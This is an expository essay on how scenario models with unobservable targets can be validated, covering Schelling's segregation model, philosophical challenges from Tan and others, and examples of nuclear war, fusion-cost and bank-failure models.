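# Validating scenario models whose targets cannot be observed

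## Scenario models and targets that cannot be observed

A scenario model describes how a possible course of events would unfold. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a written narrative. Governments, armed forces, companies and researchers use scenario models to think about events that may never happen, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of a new technology.

People usually decide whether to trust a model by comparing it with the thing it describes. They often can't do this with a scenario model, because the thing it describes isn't there to observe. Philosophers of science have studied this problem mostly through small, stylised models from economics and biology, where it is still easiest to see.

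### Models, targets and the ordinary test

In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling defines a scientific model as an artificial system that has an intended interpretation and that scientists use to learn about the world. The system may be physical, like a scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, or mathematical, like a computer simulation of the weather. The model's target is the thing it is about. In *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, Verreault-Julien (2022) gives zebras, the Canadian economy and the virus that causes COVID-19 as typical examples. Studying a model in place of its target and applying the results to the target is called surrogative reasoning. An engineer does this when she measures the lift on the scale aircraft and draws a conclusion about the full-sized one.

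Whether the result survives the trip is something she can check when the target exists. Take the standard equation for a population that lives on limited resources:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of animals, $r$ is the rate at which the population grows when resources are plentiful, and $K$ is the largest number that the habitat can support. An ecologist studying a colony of marmots estimates $r$ and $K$ from field records, uses the equation to predict the next summer's population, and then counts the animals. As long as $N$ is below $K$, the equation predicts growth. If the count is lower than the previous year's, then the estimates, the count or the equation must be wrong, and the ecologist can look for the error. Perhaps the animals live so far apart that they no longer find mates, which the equation leaves out. She adds a term for that, calculates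 again, and checks the new prediction against the following summer's count.

Economists have a version of the same loop. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000), an essay on learning from unrealistic economic models, sets out a four-step schema from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist formulates plausible generalisations about causes, deduces predictions from them, and tests the predictions. In the fourth step, the economist treats the whole package as confirmed if the predictions are correct, and otherwise weighs rival explanations of the failure. The last two steps require an observable target.

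All this work is validation, which means showing that a model is good enough for a stated use. A marmot model that is off by a tenth, for example, may be good enough for deciding whether the colony needs rescuing but useless for deciding how many animals to move to another valley.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much residential segregation could come from the separate choices of individuals, with nobody organising it. Schelling was an economist at Harvard, and he did the work by hand, with tokens on squared paper. (He was not the first to try something of the kind. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces a more general checkerboard model to the psychologist James Sakoda, who published it one issue earlier in the same journal and had an early version in his dissertation of 1949.)

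The board in Schelling's main example has 13 rows and 16 columns. He placed 138 tokens on it at random, half of them stars and half zeros, and left the other 70 squares empty. Each token stands for a person, and the stars and zeros stand for two groups, such as black and white residents. A person's neighbours are the people on the surrounding squares, of which there are eight in the interior of the board, five at an edge and three in a corner. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group. A person whose neighbourhood falls short moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, with distance measured in squares across and up or down. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the person leaves and the one they join, so some people who were content become discontented and move too. The run stops when everyone is content.

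At the start, 25 stars and 18 zeros were discontented. On average, 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's were stars, about what chance would give. Schelling then moved the discontented, working outwards from the centre of the board. When the moves stopped, five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the average star's were stars. The number of people with no neighbours from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. When he reran the same starting board from the upper left corner, the groups separated even more, and two-thirds of each group had no neighbours from the other.

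No one's demand required this outcome. Ignoring the empty squares, a simple alternation of stars and zeros would have met every demand, because half of each person's neighbours would have come from each group, but the moving rule doesn't lead to that arrangement.

The amount of segregation depends heavily on the threshold. When Schelling lowered the demand from one-half to about one-third, with the groups still equal in size, people ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with more than four at a demand of one-half or higher. He called the segregation slight in the first case and striking in the second. Retellings vary in the threshold they give. Sjölin Wirling, for instance, describes the model with a one-third rule, which makes the famous result seem to come from a milder preference than the one behind Schelling's most striking boards.

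### A possible city

Comparing the five-sixths from Schelling's checkerboard with a census figure for a city such as Detroit would test the model very little. Schelling wrote that his ultimate concern was segregation by colour in the United States, but he explicitly left out two other processes that separate people: organised discrimination, legal and illegal, and the economic sorting of rich from poor. He also warned that his numbers belong to an artificial checkerboard and probably have no quantitative counterpart in the living world. A match with the census figure could therefore be a coincidence, and anyone could attribute a mismatch to what he left out.

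Many philosophers therefore take the target to be a possible city, one where people sort themselves by mild preferences and no other cause is at work. Tan (2022) opens *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling* with the checkerboard as an example of a model whose target is possible but not actual, and argues that such models are hard to evaluate as stand-ins and that their reliability is hard to explain. "Possible" here means that the world could really have been that way, not merely that nobody has ruled it out. Sugden distinguishes claims about a possible city from claims about a real one. Someone who makes a claim about Detroit says that segregation occurs there, that mild preferences are at work there, and that the preferences cause the segregation. If the claim is about a possible city, each clause says "could" instead. Schelling's later comment, which Sugden quotes,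 fits this weaker version: "We can at least persuade ourselves that certain mechanisms could work."

The weaker claim can still refute the belief that sharp segregation must be caused by deliberate policy or strong prejudice, because a single possible city that is sharply segregated without either is a counterexample.

Sugden thought Schelling was also inviting readers to infer that similar causes operate in real cities, since otherwise his discussion of how real people behave would be irrelevant. In a 2009 follow-up, however, Sugden regretted having called Schelling's approach clearly realist. An online notebook page, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how American segregation came about. Verreault-Julien separates what such a model depicts from what people use it to reason about. *Animal Farm*, for example, depicts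 talking pigs but is about Soviet communism. By this distinction, Schelling's board depicts an imaginary city but helps people work out whether segregation in real cities needs strong prejudice. The possible-city reading is therefore fairly natural, but the board doesn't require it.

### Verification is a different job

Schelling estimated that a reader with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper could repeat his experiment in about ten minutes. Repeating it shows whether the rules produce the clusters. This is verification, which means showing that the equations or code do what the modeller intended. It doesn't require comparing the model with any city, actual or possible. Validation is testing whether the model is good enough for its use, and a program with no bugs can still fail that test.

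Even verification can be difficult when a model's rules are incomplete. Hegselmann points out that Schelling never specified what a discontented person does when two suitable squares are equally near, or when there is no suitable square. A programmer has to fill these gaps, perhaps by choosing a square at random in the first case and leaving the person in place in the second. She then verifies that the code matches her own completed version of the rules.

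Besides verification, Sargent's *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013) covers the validity of the conceptual model (are its assumptions reasonable for the purpose?), of the data, and of the model's operation (is its output accurate enough?). A missing target mainly affects the last of these, because judging an output's accuracy normally requires something to compare it with. The terms themselves are disputed. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) questioned whether modellers in the earth sciences are entitled to claim validity or verity for their numerical models, even though those models have real targets, such as aquifers and rocks.

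### Never, not yet, and must not

Targets that don't exist differ in what anyone will ever be able to observe, and when.

A perfectly competitive economy will never exist. In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that every economy satisfying certain assumptions has a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand in all markets at once. As Verreault-Julien notes, the assumptions are so unrealistic that no actual economy satisfies them all. Waiting therefore won't make such an economy observable, but economists can already observe how far a given market departs from the ideal, for example because sellers know more about the goods than buyers do. Schelling's city will probably never exist either, since nobody expects a city with no landlords, no banks and no differences in income.

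Some models of future technologies have targets that cannot be observed yet but may be later. One example is a model of what electricity from a commercial fusion power station would cost. No such station exists, but engineers can already test magnets and materials, and if somebody builds the station, its accounts will show the actual cost. Investors and governments want the model to help them decide whether to build, so they have to decide before that cost can be observed. The observation may also never come, though a long wait doesn't by itself show that it won't. If a station does open, its design may differ from the one in the model. A wrong cost estimate would then be hard to interpret, because the error could come from the modeller's reasoning or from the change in design.

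A nuclear war between large powers could happen at any time, since the weapons exist and people have the authority to launch them. Parts of the target have already been observed, in the two cities that the United States destroyed in 1945, in decades of test explosions, and in false alarms. The whole could be observed only if someone fought the war, which no one should do to gather data. The observation would also come too late for prevention, the most important use of a model. Years of peace don't test a model of what would follow a launch, because it makes no prediction about years without one. If leaders become more cautious because of the model, it may also help prevent the war that could have shown whether it was accurate.

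### Equations, code and stories

The competitive economy also differs from the other two examples in that Arrow and Debreu proved an equilibrium exists without describing how an economy would reach it. To produce a course of events, a scenario model needs a starting state and a way of getting from each state to the next. Schelling's board starts from a random scatter, and the moving rule determines how it changes.

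A model can get from one state to the next using equations, a program or a writer's judgement. The Lotka–Volterra model, another of Tan's examples, uses a pair of equations to link the numbers of a predator and its prey, and from given starting numbers the two populations rise and fall in cycles. A program can apply Schelling's rule to thousands of simulated households. In a written narrative, such as one about a crisis that begins with a misread radar screen and ends in a nuclear exchange, the writer judges what each person would do next. Many scenario models combine these methods, for example by using a story for the decisions and a calculation for the blast damage.

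A narrative can serve as a model. Sugden compares a credible economic model to a realistic novel, where the characters are invented but the reader still notices when one of them acts out of character. A narrative can also include things that nobody knows how to write as an equation, such as a president's fear of looking weak. But it is harder to verify than a model with a complete set of rules. If two people start from the same board and apply the same rules in the same order but get different results, one of them has made a mistake that the other can find. Two careful readers of the crisis narrative can disagree about whether the president would have given the order without either having made a mistake.

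## Why a missing target makes a model hard to trust

An ecologist can count marmots and find out that her population equation is wrong, but someone modelling a merely possible city has nothing to count. Tan bases two challenges on this difference. Both assume that a model can be wrong about what is possible. If every world a modeller could describe were a way the real world might have been, models of possible worlds could never fail and nobody would need to check them.

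### Targets that turn out to be impossible

Philosophers use the term "objective possibility" for a way the world could really have been. Such a possibility seems to have to obey at least the laws of nature. A frictionless plane breaks them, because friction comes from electromagnetic forces between molecules, and a world without it would need different forces. People find such a plane easy to imagine because they have seen smoother and smoother surfaces and can extend the trend, but Tan points out that this doesn't make it possible.

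The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey are a more awkward case:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate $a$ when nothing eats them, and the predators die off at rate $d$ when they have nothing to eat. Each meeting between the species reduces the prey by an amount set by $b$ and increases the predators by an amount set by $c$. Suppose $a$ and $d$ are 1, $b$ and $c$ are 0.1, and we start with 40 prey and 10 predators. The prey then fall to about 0.8 of an animal and climb back to 40. A real population that fell below one animal would be extinct. Taken literally, the equations describe an ecosystem that contains fractions of organisms. Tan argues that this would be impossible even under different laws of nature, because organisms aren't the kind of thing that comes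 in fractions.

Biologists' optimality models, which explain a trait by showing that it strikes the best balance between competing needs, often assume an infinite population. Such a population would presumably need infinite habitable space, and Tan also doubts that this is possible, though with less confidence. An example from economics is weaker. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Tan says perfect information, taken literally, would have to travel instantly, which relativity forbids. But a seller can learn how good her car is by driving it for five years, which doesn't require information to travel instantly.

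One could respond that no ecologist takes the fractions literally either. Frigg and Nguyen criticise literalism about models in a related debate about whether using literally false models should change our view of what knowledge is. The ecologist could read 0.8 as a density, such as 0.8 hares per square kilometre, which is possible. She then has to decide which of the model's results apply to real hares. A recovery from 0.8 to 40 hares per square kilometre makes sense across a large region, but not on an island of one square kilometre, where the hares would have died out. A less literal reading therefore removes the fractional hares, but she can still be wrong about what could happen.

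Tan accepts that many models describe real possibilities, and gives a model of the best length of copulation for dung flies as a likely example. Tan claims only that setting out to describe a possibility doesn't guarantee success. The same is true of narratives, since a war scenario can read smoothly and still have tanks advance farther in a day than their fuel allows.

### Nothing to compare the model with

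The surrogacy challenge starts from a model's role as a stand-in for its target. How closely the two must match depends on the model's purpose, and Tan doesn't propose a general standard. Whatever the standard, people judge a stand-in by comparing what happens in the model with what happens in the target and deciding whether the match is good enough. Nobody can observe or manipulate a city that doesn't exist, so nobody can judge a model of it as a stand-in, even with better instruments.

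There may still be other evidence that the target is possible, such as an established theory that allows for it. Tan accepts this but objects that such evidence doesn't come from comparing the model with its target. For example, a reader who finds Schelling's city believable has examined only the checkerboard. Philosophers would then need one account of how we know that ordinary models succeed and another for models of possibilities, even though both kinds are supposed to do the same job.

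Needing two accounts is a drawback for a philosophical theory, but it isn't by itself a reason to distrust a model. An engineer designing a bridge also has a target that doesn't exist yet, and she can't test it under load until it's built. People trust her calculations because the same equations have worked for many earlier bridges. That record isn't a comparison with the new bridge, but this wouldn't bother them much. They should worry more if the design is unlike any earlier one, since the record is then much weaker evidence.

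### Ordinary models and unobserved cases

Scientists also use ordinary models to draw conclusions about cases nobody has observed. The ideal gas law implies that if a sealed flask of krypton were at a higher pressure, its temperature would be higher too, though the krypton may never be in that state. For many systems, such as financial markets and ecosystems, nobody can create the state to test the model's prediction. If claims about unobserved cases are a problem, the surrogacy challenge seems to threaten most of science, an objection an anonymous referee raised with Tan.

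Tan replies that the gas law is about an actual flask of krypton, even though the property it attributes to the krypton concerns what would happen. People can observe the flask. Nobody can move the Moon to see how the Earth's pull on it changes with distance, but astronomers can observe the Moon, so they can still test Newton's law as a description of the Earth and Moon. For a model of a merely possible city, there is no actual city to observe.

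The reply works well for the Moon, partly because the Moon's distance from the Earth varies by about a tenth over each orbit, so astronomers can see how the pull changes over part of the range. They have also checked the law on many other bodies at other distances. The reply works less well for a model of what would happen to a country's banks if half of them failed in one week. The banks exist, and regulators collect their accounts every quarter, so by Tan's test the model has an actual target that people can observe. But decades of accounts from ordinary years may reveal little about that week. An actual target guarantees that some comparison is possible, but not that the comparison will be relevant to the case the model is for, and scenario models are often for cases like the failed banks.

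### Being right without an explanation

The reliability challenge would remain even if every hypothetical model were correct. Physicists' models of the atom are good because experiments exposed errors in earlier versions and physicists revised them. Nobody has revised a model of a merely possible economy after observing that economy. If such models are right about what is possible, Tan wants to know how they came to be right.

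The challenge has a well-known parallel in the philosophy of mathematics, named after Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field. Many philosophers think that numbers exist outside space and time. If so, numbers can't reflect light, leave traces or affect anyone's brain. Yet mathematicians hold many beliefs about them, and these beliefs seem to be true. Field granted that numbers exist, and even that there may be good reasons for believing in them. He asked philosophers to "explain how our beliefs about these remote entities can so well reflect the facts", not to prove that the beliefs are true. He thought that if no explanation is possible even in principle, that undermines the belief in numbers. Tan raises the same challenge about possibilities, because they seem just as remote.

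An estimate can turn out to be right even though people had no good reason to rely on it. Suppose a consultant estimates the cost of electricity from the first commercial fusion station by doubling the cost for an ordinary nuclear plant, because doubling feels about right. Years later the station opens, and its accounts match the estimate. Investors who relied on the figure still had no good reason to do so, and they would have none for relying on the consultant's next one. Tan worries that the beliefs we take from hypothetical models are unjustified in the same way.

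A new source of evidence often raises the same question again. Someone might support Schelling's checkerboard by running it as a computer simulation, but the simulation would use Schelling's own rules, and the doubt was whether those rules describe a possible city. Tan allows that simulation can help where well-supported laws already settle what is possible, as in some work in cosmology. But the checkerboard is an autonomous model, meaning that Schelling stipulated its assumptions instead of drawing them from an established theory. The Lotka–Volterra equations are plausibly another. Judging a model by how credible it seems raises the same question, because a reader would need some reason to think that what seems credible to her is a good guide to what is possible.

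Some sources of evidence pass this test because we can explain why they are reliable. Eyesight, for example, is reliable about tables because light travels from the table to the eye. Tan accepts a similar explanation for models that physicists use to work out what the known laws of nature permit: scientists found those laws by observation, and their general success in finding laws explains why the models are reliable. This explanation doesn't extend easily to models of a perfectly competitive economy. Such an economy may break no law of nature, but neither does an economy that behaves quite differently, so the laws don't explain how economists could have got this one right.

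### Possibility on the cheap

One solution is to lower the standard for possibility. If "possible" only means free of contradiction, a mathematical proof can show that a model's target is possible. Tan mentions this option without much enthusiasm. Some critics of general equilibrium theory complain that a mathematical possibility alone has no economic content, because markets are physical things and consistent equations may not describe anything that could be built or traded in. Sometimes a modeller only wants a proof of consistency, but a general who asks whether an invasion could succeed wants to know more than whether the plan is consistent.

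Tan prefers to deny that the targets are missing, and cites the philosophers James Nguyen and Philippe Verreault-Julien, who interpret supposedly hypothetical models as models of actual things.

### Models of what real things are disposed to do

Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised, can accurately represent real systems without closely resembling them. They give up precision for generality. In a passage quoted by Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, Nguyen interprets the checkerboard model as showing that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour "has a susceptibility towards global segregation". Chicago could have that susceptibility, which is a disposition, meaning a property that shows itself only in certain circumstances. Glass, for example,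 is fragile even when nobody drops it. Akerlof's model would similarly show that sellers knowing more than buyers pushes a real market away from equilibrium, other things being equal.

If we read the claim as describing a disposition, the target exists, and the claim can be true even if something else keeps the disposition from taking effect. For example, a smoker is disposed to develop lung cancer even if she never develops it.

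Verreault-Julien agrees that the checkerboard correctly identifies a disposition but denies that the disposition explains the segregation of real cities. One test of an explanation is to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. Surveys suggest that many people want much more than a modest share of neighbours from their own group, and some researchers blame discrimination in housing. So real cities would probably have been segregated even if nobody had the mild preferences in the model. Those preferences could produce segregation, but Verreault-Julien concludes that this gives only a possible explanation.

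A model of one disposition is also hard to trust when nobody knows how that disposition combines with others. Reutlinger and colleagues, whose argument Verreault-Julien discusses, contrast segregation with a falling leaf. Physicists know how to combine gravity with air resistance, so they can still learn something definite about the leaf from a model that leaves out the air. Nobody has a comparable rule for combining mild preferences with prejudice, rents and the conduct of estate agents.

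When a model is about an event that hasn't occurred, the dispositional reading gives the modeller something real to study. If the model is meant to show that two countries' early-warning systems make them susceptible to launching missiles by mistake, she can inspect the radars, computers and chains of command. But people know that glass is fragile because they have broken a lot of it, whereas nobody has seen a mistaken launch of this kind, so evidence for the susceptibility has to come from false alarms, exercises and the behaviour of the parts. Susceptibility is also a weak claim, because it leaves open whether an officer who distrusts the alarm will nearly always stop the launch, which is the first thing a government would want to know. A claim that gives up precision for generality suits Schelling's lesson much better than it suits a forecast.

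### An actual target under an imaginary description

Verreault-Julien's 2022 argument covers more cases because it doesn't depend on dispositions. It starts from how people use models. The ratchet-and-pawl machine in Richard Feynman's physics lectures is an imaginary device that seems to get useful work out of the random motion of molecules by allowing a wheel to turn only one way. Feynman used it to show why no such device can work. British patent examiners apply the same sort of reasoning to real designs when they reject perpetual motion machines because they clearly conflict with well-established physical laws. Verreault-Julien argues that if a model supports true conclusions about real machines, its target must be something actual, such as heat engines in general.

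Verreault-Julien treats the hawk–dove model in biology the same way. John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other. A standard explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Their model, a simple game between imaginary animals, showed that selection acting on individuals could be enough to explain it. No real population fits the game, but the restraint is real, and Verreault-Julien counts it as the model's target.

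Another advantage of the argument is that it doesn't need merely possible objects or a theory of how we know about them. Its weak step is to infer that a model's target is actual because people use the model to reason about actual things. That reasoning may have an intermediate stage. When Schelling's possible city serves as a counterexample, the reasoning ends with real cities, but its first stage depends on the claim that the imagined city is possible, and that claim needs support. Verreault-Julien argues only that the actual-target reading fits the usual examples better, and allows that some models may have targets that aren't actual.

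The paper's most useful example for an event that hasn't occurred is a coffee mug. A theory of the mug on your desk may include a model in which the mug is broken, and that model is still about your mug even though the mug is intact. In the same way, a model of a nuclear war can be about the existing arsenals and governments in a state they have never been in. This seems right, and it fits a war model better than it fits Schelling's board, because the war modeller means actual missiles and countries. She can check the model against them and find, for instance, that it has the wrong number of submarines. The fusion station is less like the mug because no station exists yet for the model to show in a different state. Its modeller would have to name other actual targets, such as magnets and building costs.

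If the war model has an actual target, the surrogacy challenge no longer applies in its original form, because people can compare the model with something. The reliability challenge returns, but now concerns the step from peace to war. Even if the modeller counted every submarine correctly, that wouldn't explain how she could be right about what the captains would do on the third day. The person modelling the failed banks faces a similar problem.

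### Models as tools for answering questions

Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, treats a model as an artifact that people make to investigate a question. She doesn't look for a different target, and she thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on the relation between a model and its target. On her view, the justification for trusting a model comes partly from the knowledge its makers build into it and partly from checking it against other models, experiments, observations and background theory. She expects this checking to be indirect and usually inconclusive.

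One of her examples comes from a dispute about inflation. Milton Friedman and his co-workers had found that turning points in the growth of the money supply came before turning points in national income, and took this as evidence that money drives income. James Tobin built a model economy in which investment and government spending determine income and the money supply merely responds. The model produced the same timing Friedman had found. Tobin said he didn't believe any real economy worked this way. He used the model to show that the order of events alone couldn't settle which caused which.

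Knuuttila leaves open whether Tobin's economy could exist, since central banks do influence the money supply. The model only needs to be consistent to serve as an objection to inferring causes from timing. But if Friedman had replied that no economy could work like that, a defender of the model would have had to show that one could.

Her other example did get such a demonstration. The repressilator is an artificial circuit of three genes in a loop, each producing a protein that shuts down the next. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler modeled it with equations, and their simulations indicated that the protein levels could rise and fall in a steady rhythm. No known organism had this circuit. They then built it and put it into *E. coli* bacteria, with a fluorescent protein to make the rhythm visible. The bacteria did pulse, but irregularly, and the timing and strength of the pulses differed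 from cell to cell, which the original equations hadn't predicted. Adding random fluctuations to the model reproduced the irregularity.

Other researchers built an electronic version of the circuit, in which voltages represent protein levels. It kept a regular rhythm despite noise, and several copies could pulse in step. The bacteria didn't, and the researchers couldn't use the electronic version to find out why because they had no good way of matching electronic quantities to biochemical ones.

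Knuuttila's view answers the reliability challenge only as well as the knowledge built into the model allows. Elowitz and Leibler used well-studied genes, which helps to explain why their equations were partly right. A modeller who stipulates her assumptions has much less knowledge to support them. The repressilator is also persuasive because somebody built it. Its target then existed, so the researchers could observe it, find an error and revise the model, just as the ecologist does with her marmots. Fusion engineers can do the same with prototypes, at great expense. Nobody can do this for a nuclear war, so a modeller has to rely on built-in knowledge and indirect checks.

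### Models built from close approximations

Some economists say that parts of real economies, such as agriculture, come close to perfect competition. Tan concedes that this resemblance is some confirmation that models of perfect competition are reliable, but says it doesn't explain why they are, because economists didn't get the models from studying farms. If modellers did construct their models according to how closely they approximated real markets, they could easily answer both challenges, because they would have something to compare the model with, and the comparison would explain why the model was right.

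The concession may apply more widely than Tan suggests. Suppose economists stipulate twenty models without looking at any market, compare them all with the wheat trade, and keep the two that fit. Although nobody constructed those two from observations of wheat, their fit is no longer a coincidence, because the economists discarded the models that didn't fit. Selection after the fact can largely replace careful construction, as long as the comparison is strict enough to eliminate bad models and people are willing to discard them.

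To trust a model, we need its target to be close to what people have observed, and parts of one scenario can differ widely in how close they are. A modeller can fit a blast calculation to past nuclear explosions, so applying it to a city that no bomb has hit takes her a fairly short way beyond the evidence. But she has no close approximation for how two governments would behave after each had lost ten cities.

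## Deciding what the model is meant to show

How far a modeller can safely go beyond the evidence depends on what she wants to conclude. Suppose a central bank models a week in which ten of a country's 20 banks fail. The banks lend to each other, so each failed bank causes losses at the banks that lent to it. On Monday the largest one fails and repays nothing. Any other bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, the money its owners lose before anyone else does. Depositors also withdraw money from banks that look weak.

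The central bank's staff could draw at least six conclusions from this run.

| Kind of claim | What the staff would say |
|---|---|
| Not ruled out by what we know | Nothing we know excludes a week in which ten banks fail. |
| Objectively possible | Our banking system really could lose ten banks in a week. |
| Plausible | There are realistic conditions in which people would act in ways that lead to such a week. |
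| Probable to a stated degree | There is a 2% chance of such a week in the next ten years. |
| Conditional | If the largest bank fails and the government does nothing, at least nine others will fail within the week. |
| Comparative | A limit on loans between banks would prevent more failures than a higher capital requirement. |

The first four claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each usually needs more evidence than the one above it. The conditional and comparative claims don't fit this order because neither needs an overall forecast. The staff can defend the conditional claim without knowing how likely the largest bank is to fail, and they can rank two policies without knowing how many banks would fail under either.

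### Two meanings of "possible"

The philosophers Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue that other philosophers often fail to separate epistemic from objective possibility when discussing science. Something is epistemically possible for a person or group if nothing they know rules it out, whereas objective possibility doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

Neither kind of possibility guarantees the other. For all anyone knows, a decimal digit of pi that nobody has calculated could be any of the ten digits, but nine of those were never possible. The investment bank Lehman Brothers could have found a buyer in September 2008, even though we now know that it went bankrupt.

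The two kinds of possibility also need different evidence. Showing that something is epistemically possible requires checking that it doesn't conflict with anything people know, which is easier the less they know. Showing that it is objectively possible requires a positive reason, such as a well-supported theory that allows for it or a similar event that has already happened.

Suppose the bank model assumes that customers can withdraw half of a bank's deposits in an hour by phone. A member of staff asks around her office, and because nobody knows of a limit that would prevent this, she marks the assumption "possible". The finance minister later reads in a summary of the model that a bank could lose half its deposits in an hour, and takes this as a finding about the payment system. But the only evidence is that some people in one office didn't know of a limit. An engineer who checked the system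 might find that it stops withdrawals at a tenth of deposits per hour. The same mistake is easy to make with any event that few people have studied, including an AI catastrophe.

### How-possibly explanations

Scientists often use a model to explain how something could happen without claiming that it does happen that way. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. William Dray, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, imagined a radio listener who hears that a baseball player has caught a ball twenty feet above the ground and can't see how anyone could do that. Then she learns that the player climbed a ladder on the scorekeeper's platform, which removes her reason for thinking the catch impossible. In Dray's example, the player actually did use the ladder, but later philosophers mostly use the term for an explanation that may not be the actual one.

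Schelling's checkerboard model provides a how-possibly explanation of segregation. This could mean that mild preferences could segregate a city, which is a claim about objective possibility, or that, for all we know, they did segregate Detroit, which is a claim about epistemic possibility. Surveys of what neighbours people want count only against the claim about Detroit.

We can use a how-possibly explanation to answer someone who says that a future event can't happen, even though there is nothing to explain yet. If the minister says that ten banks can't fail together because each has enough capital to survive on its own, the staff can show her how one bank's failure uses up the next bank's capital. But she may instead object that the central bank would lend to any bank in trouble, and the staff can't use the model to answer that because it leaves out emergency lending.

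### Truth and adequacy

Some users want to know whether the model is true. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes et al., 1994) argues that nobody can show this for a model of a natural system. The paper uses "verify" to mean proving something true, not just checking that the code does what the modeller intended. A modeller can prove that a result follows from her assumptions, but the proof guarantees the result in the world only if the system is closed, so that nothing she left out can affect it.

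They illustrate this with a scientist who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a colleague finds that she isn't at home and concludes that the statement was false. But it was a true statement of her intention, and something it didn't mention had prevented her from staying home.

Groundwater models have the same weakness. A hydrologist may measure how easily water passes through small samples of rock, but each block of her model is tens of metres across, and she doesn't know exactly how to convert the sample measurements into values for the blocks. If a prediction fails, she can't easily tell which part is at fault. A prediction can also succeed because two errors cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues therefore thought that a match with observations could only confirm a model, by which they meant partially support it.

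Others have dropped truth as the standard. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, denied that validation certifies a model as true, and asked modellers to state their criteria because no universal standard exists. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even saying a model is confirmed can mislead people. Modellers usually know that their model is false, since they simplified it on purpose. If they say that a match with data confirms the model, users may also trust its other results, including those that the simplifications have made inaccurate.

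Parker would rather ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, which she defines in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose on that occasion, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way would very likely achieve the purpose. The consultant's lucky guess about fusion electricity was adequate in a single instance, but investors need a method that is adequate for a type of use.

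One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause along a coast. Forecasters want to predict whether the water at particular places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters, their procedure and their circumstances, such as working computers and a climate like today's. If any of these changes, the model may no longer be adequate, even if its equations stay the same.

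Parker also discusses a model whose results nobody can check before they need them. Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100, without knowing how much the climate would change. Their model had to be roughly right about floods and droughts, and fast enough for planners to explore many policies within a five-year programme. A slower, more detailed model might have represented the delta better but been less useful for this purpose.

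Judging adequacy can still require the missing observations. Parker points out that a model can be adequate even if nobody ever uses it, because adequacy concerns what would happen if people did, but anyone who calls it adequate still needs grounds. People can check the storm-surge model because hurricanes return every year, but they have no comparable record of failures of this country's largest bank. If the purpose is to predict the week of such a failure, the surrogacy challenge therefore applies to the model's adequacy as well as its accuracy. Parker's view helps mainly because the staff can choose a more modest purpose, for which they can get evidence.

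### Using models that nobody can validate

In 1992 James Hodges and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US armed forces, set out when a model can be validated for prediction. People must be able to observe and measure the situation being modelled, and to collect plenty of data for testing predictions. The situation's structure must stay constant over time and across changes in conditions that the model leaves out.

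The bank model does badly by these standards. Regulators have seen few weeks like the one in the model. Depositors who once had to queue outside a branch can now withdraw money from home, so the structure has changed. A government's decision to rescue a bank may also depend on an approaching election, which the model doesn't include.

A year earlier, in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) had asked what such models are still good for. He called a model "bad" if it is contradicted by data, grossly implausible in some respect, or merely conjectural, and he thought most models of military combat were bad. His six uses are organising data, running part of an automatic system, arguing a fortiori, helping people think, helping to sell an idea, and training people.

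Each use of a model has its own test. The US Air Force's DRIVE program, for instance, schedules repairs with a model in which parts fail more predictably than they really do. Hodges argued that this doesn't matter if the repair system works well, which can be measured without the model. Models of nuclear exchanges can also help analysts organise their data on weapons. But Hodges denied that this use justifies the models' results, because they depend on assumptions about nuclear war, most of which have no evidence behind them.

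An a fortiori argument is one that holds even more strongly in the real case than in the model. RAND analysts used a combat simulation called JANUS, in which new weapons worked as advertised and nothing went wrong by accident. A weapon that does badly in JANUS would do even worse in a real battle, so an army can reject it, but a good result may only mean that the simulation was too easy.

An argument that uses a model as a limit on the real situation must meet three conditions. The conclusion must follow if the model is accurate, the model must actually mark such a limit, and reality must differ from the model in ways that favour the conclusion. Analysts can check the third condition by rerunning the model only if the model's sole fault is that they don't know the right input values. Otherwise they need information about the real situation.

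The central bank's staff could easily get that step wrong. Suppose they rerun their model with depositors who never withdraw anything, and eight banks still fail. They can't conclude that at least eight banks would fail in reality, because the model leaves out both withdrawals, which could cause more failures, and emergency lending, which would save some banks. They would have a much better argument for that conclusion if eight banks still failed after they added the most generous emergency lending the law allows.

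Hodges was more sceptical of people who say that a bad model gives them insight. He argued that such a model can reveal only its own assumptions, though a surprising result may prompt someone to learn about the world. He accepted that people can build models purely to explore ideas, but every policy model he had seen was intended to influence a decision.

### Exploratory modelling

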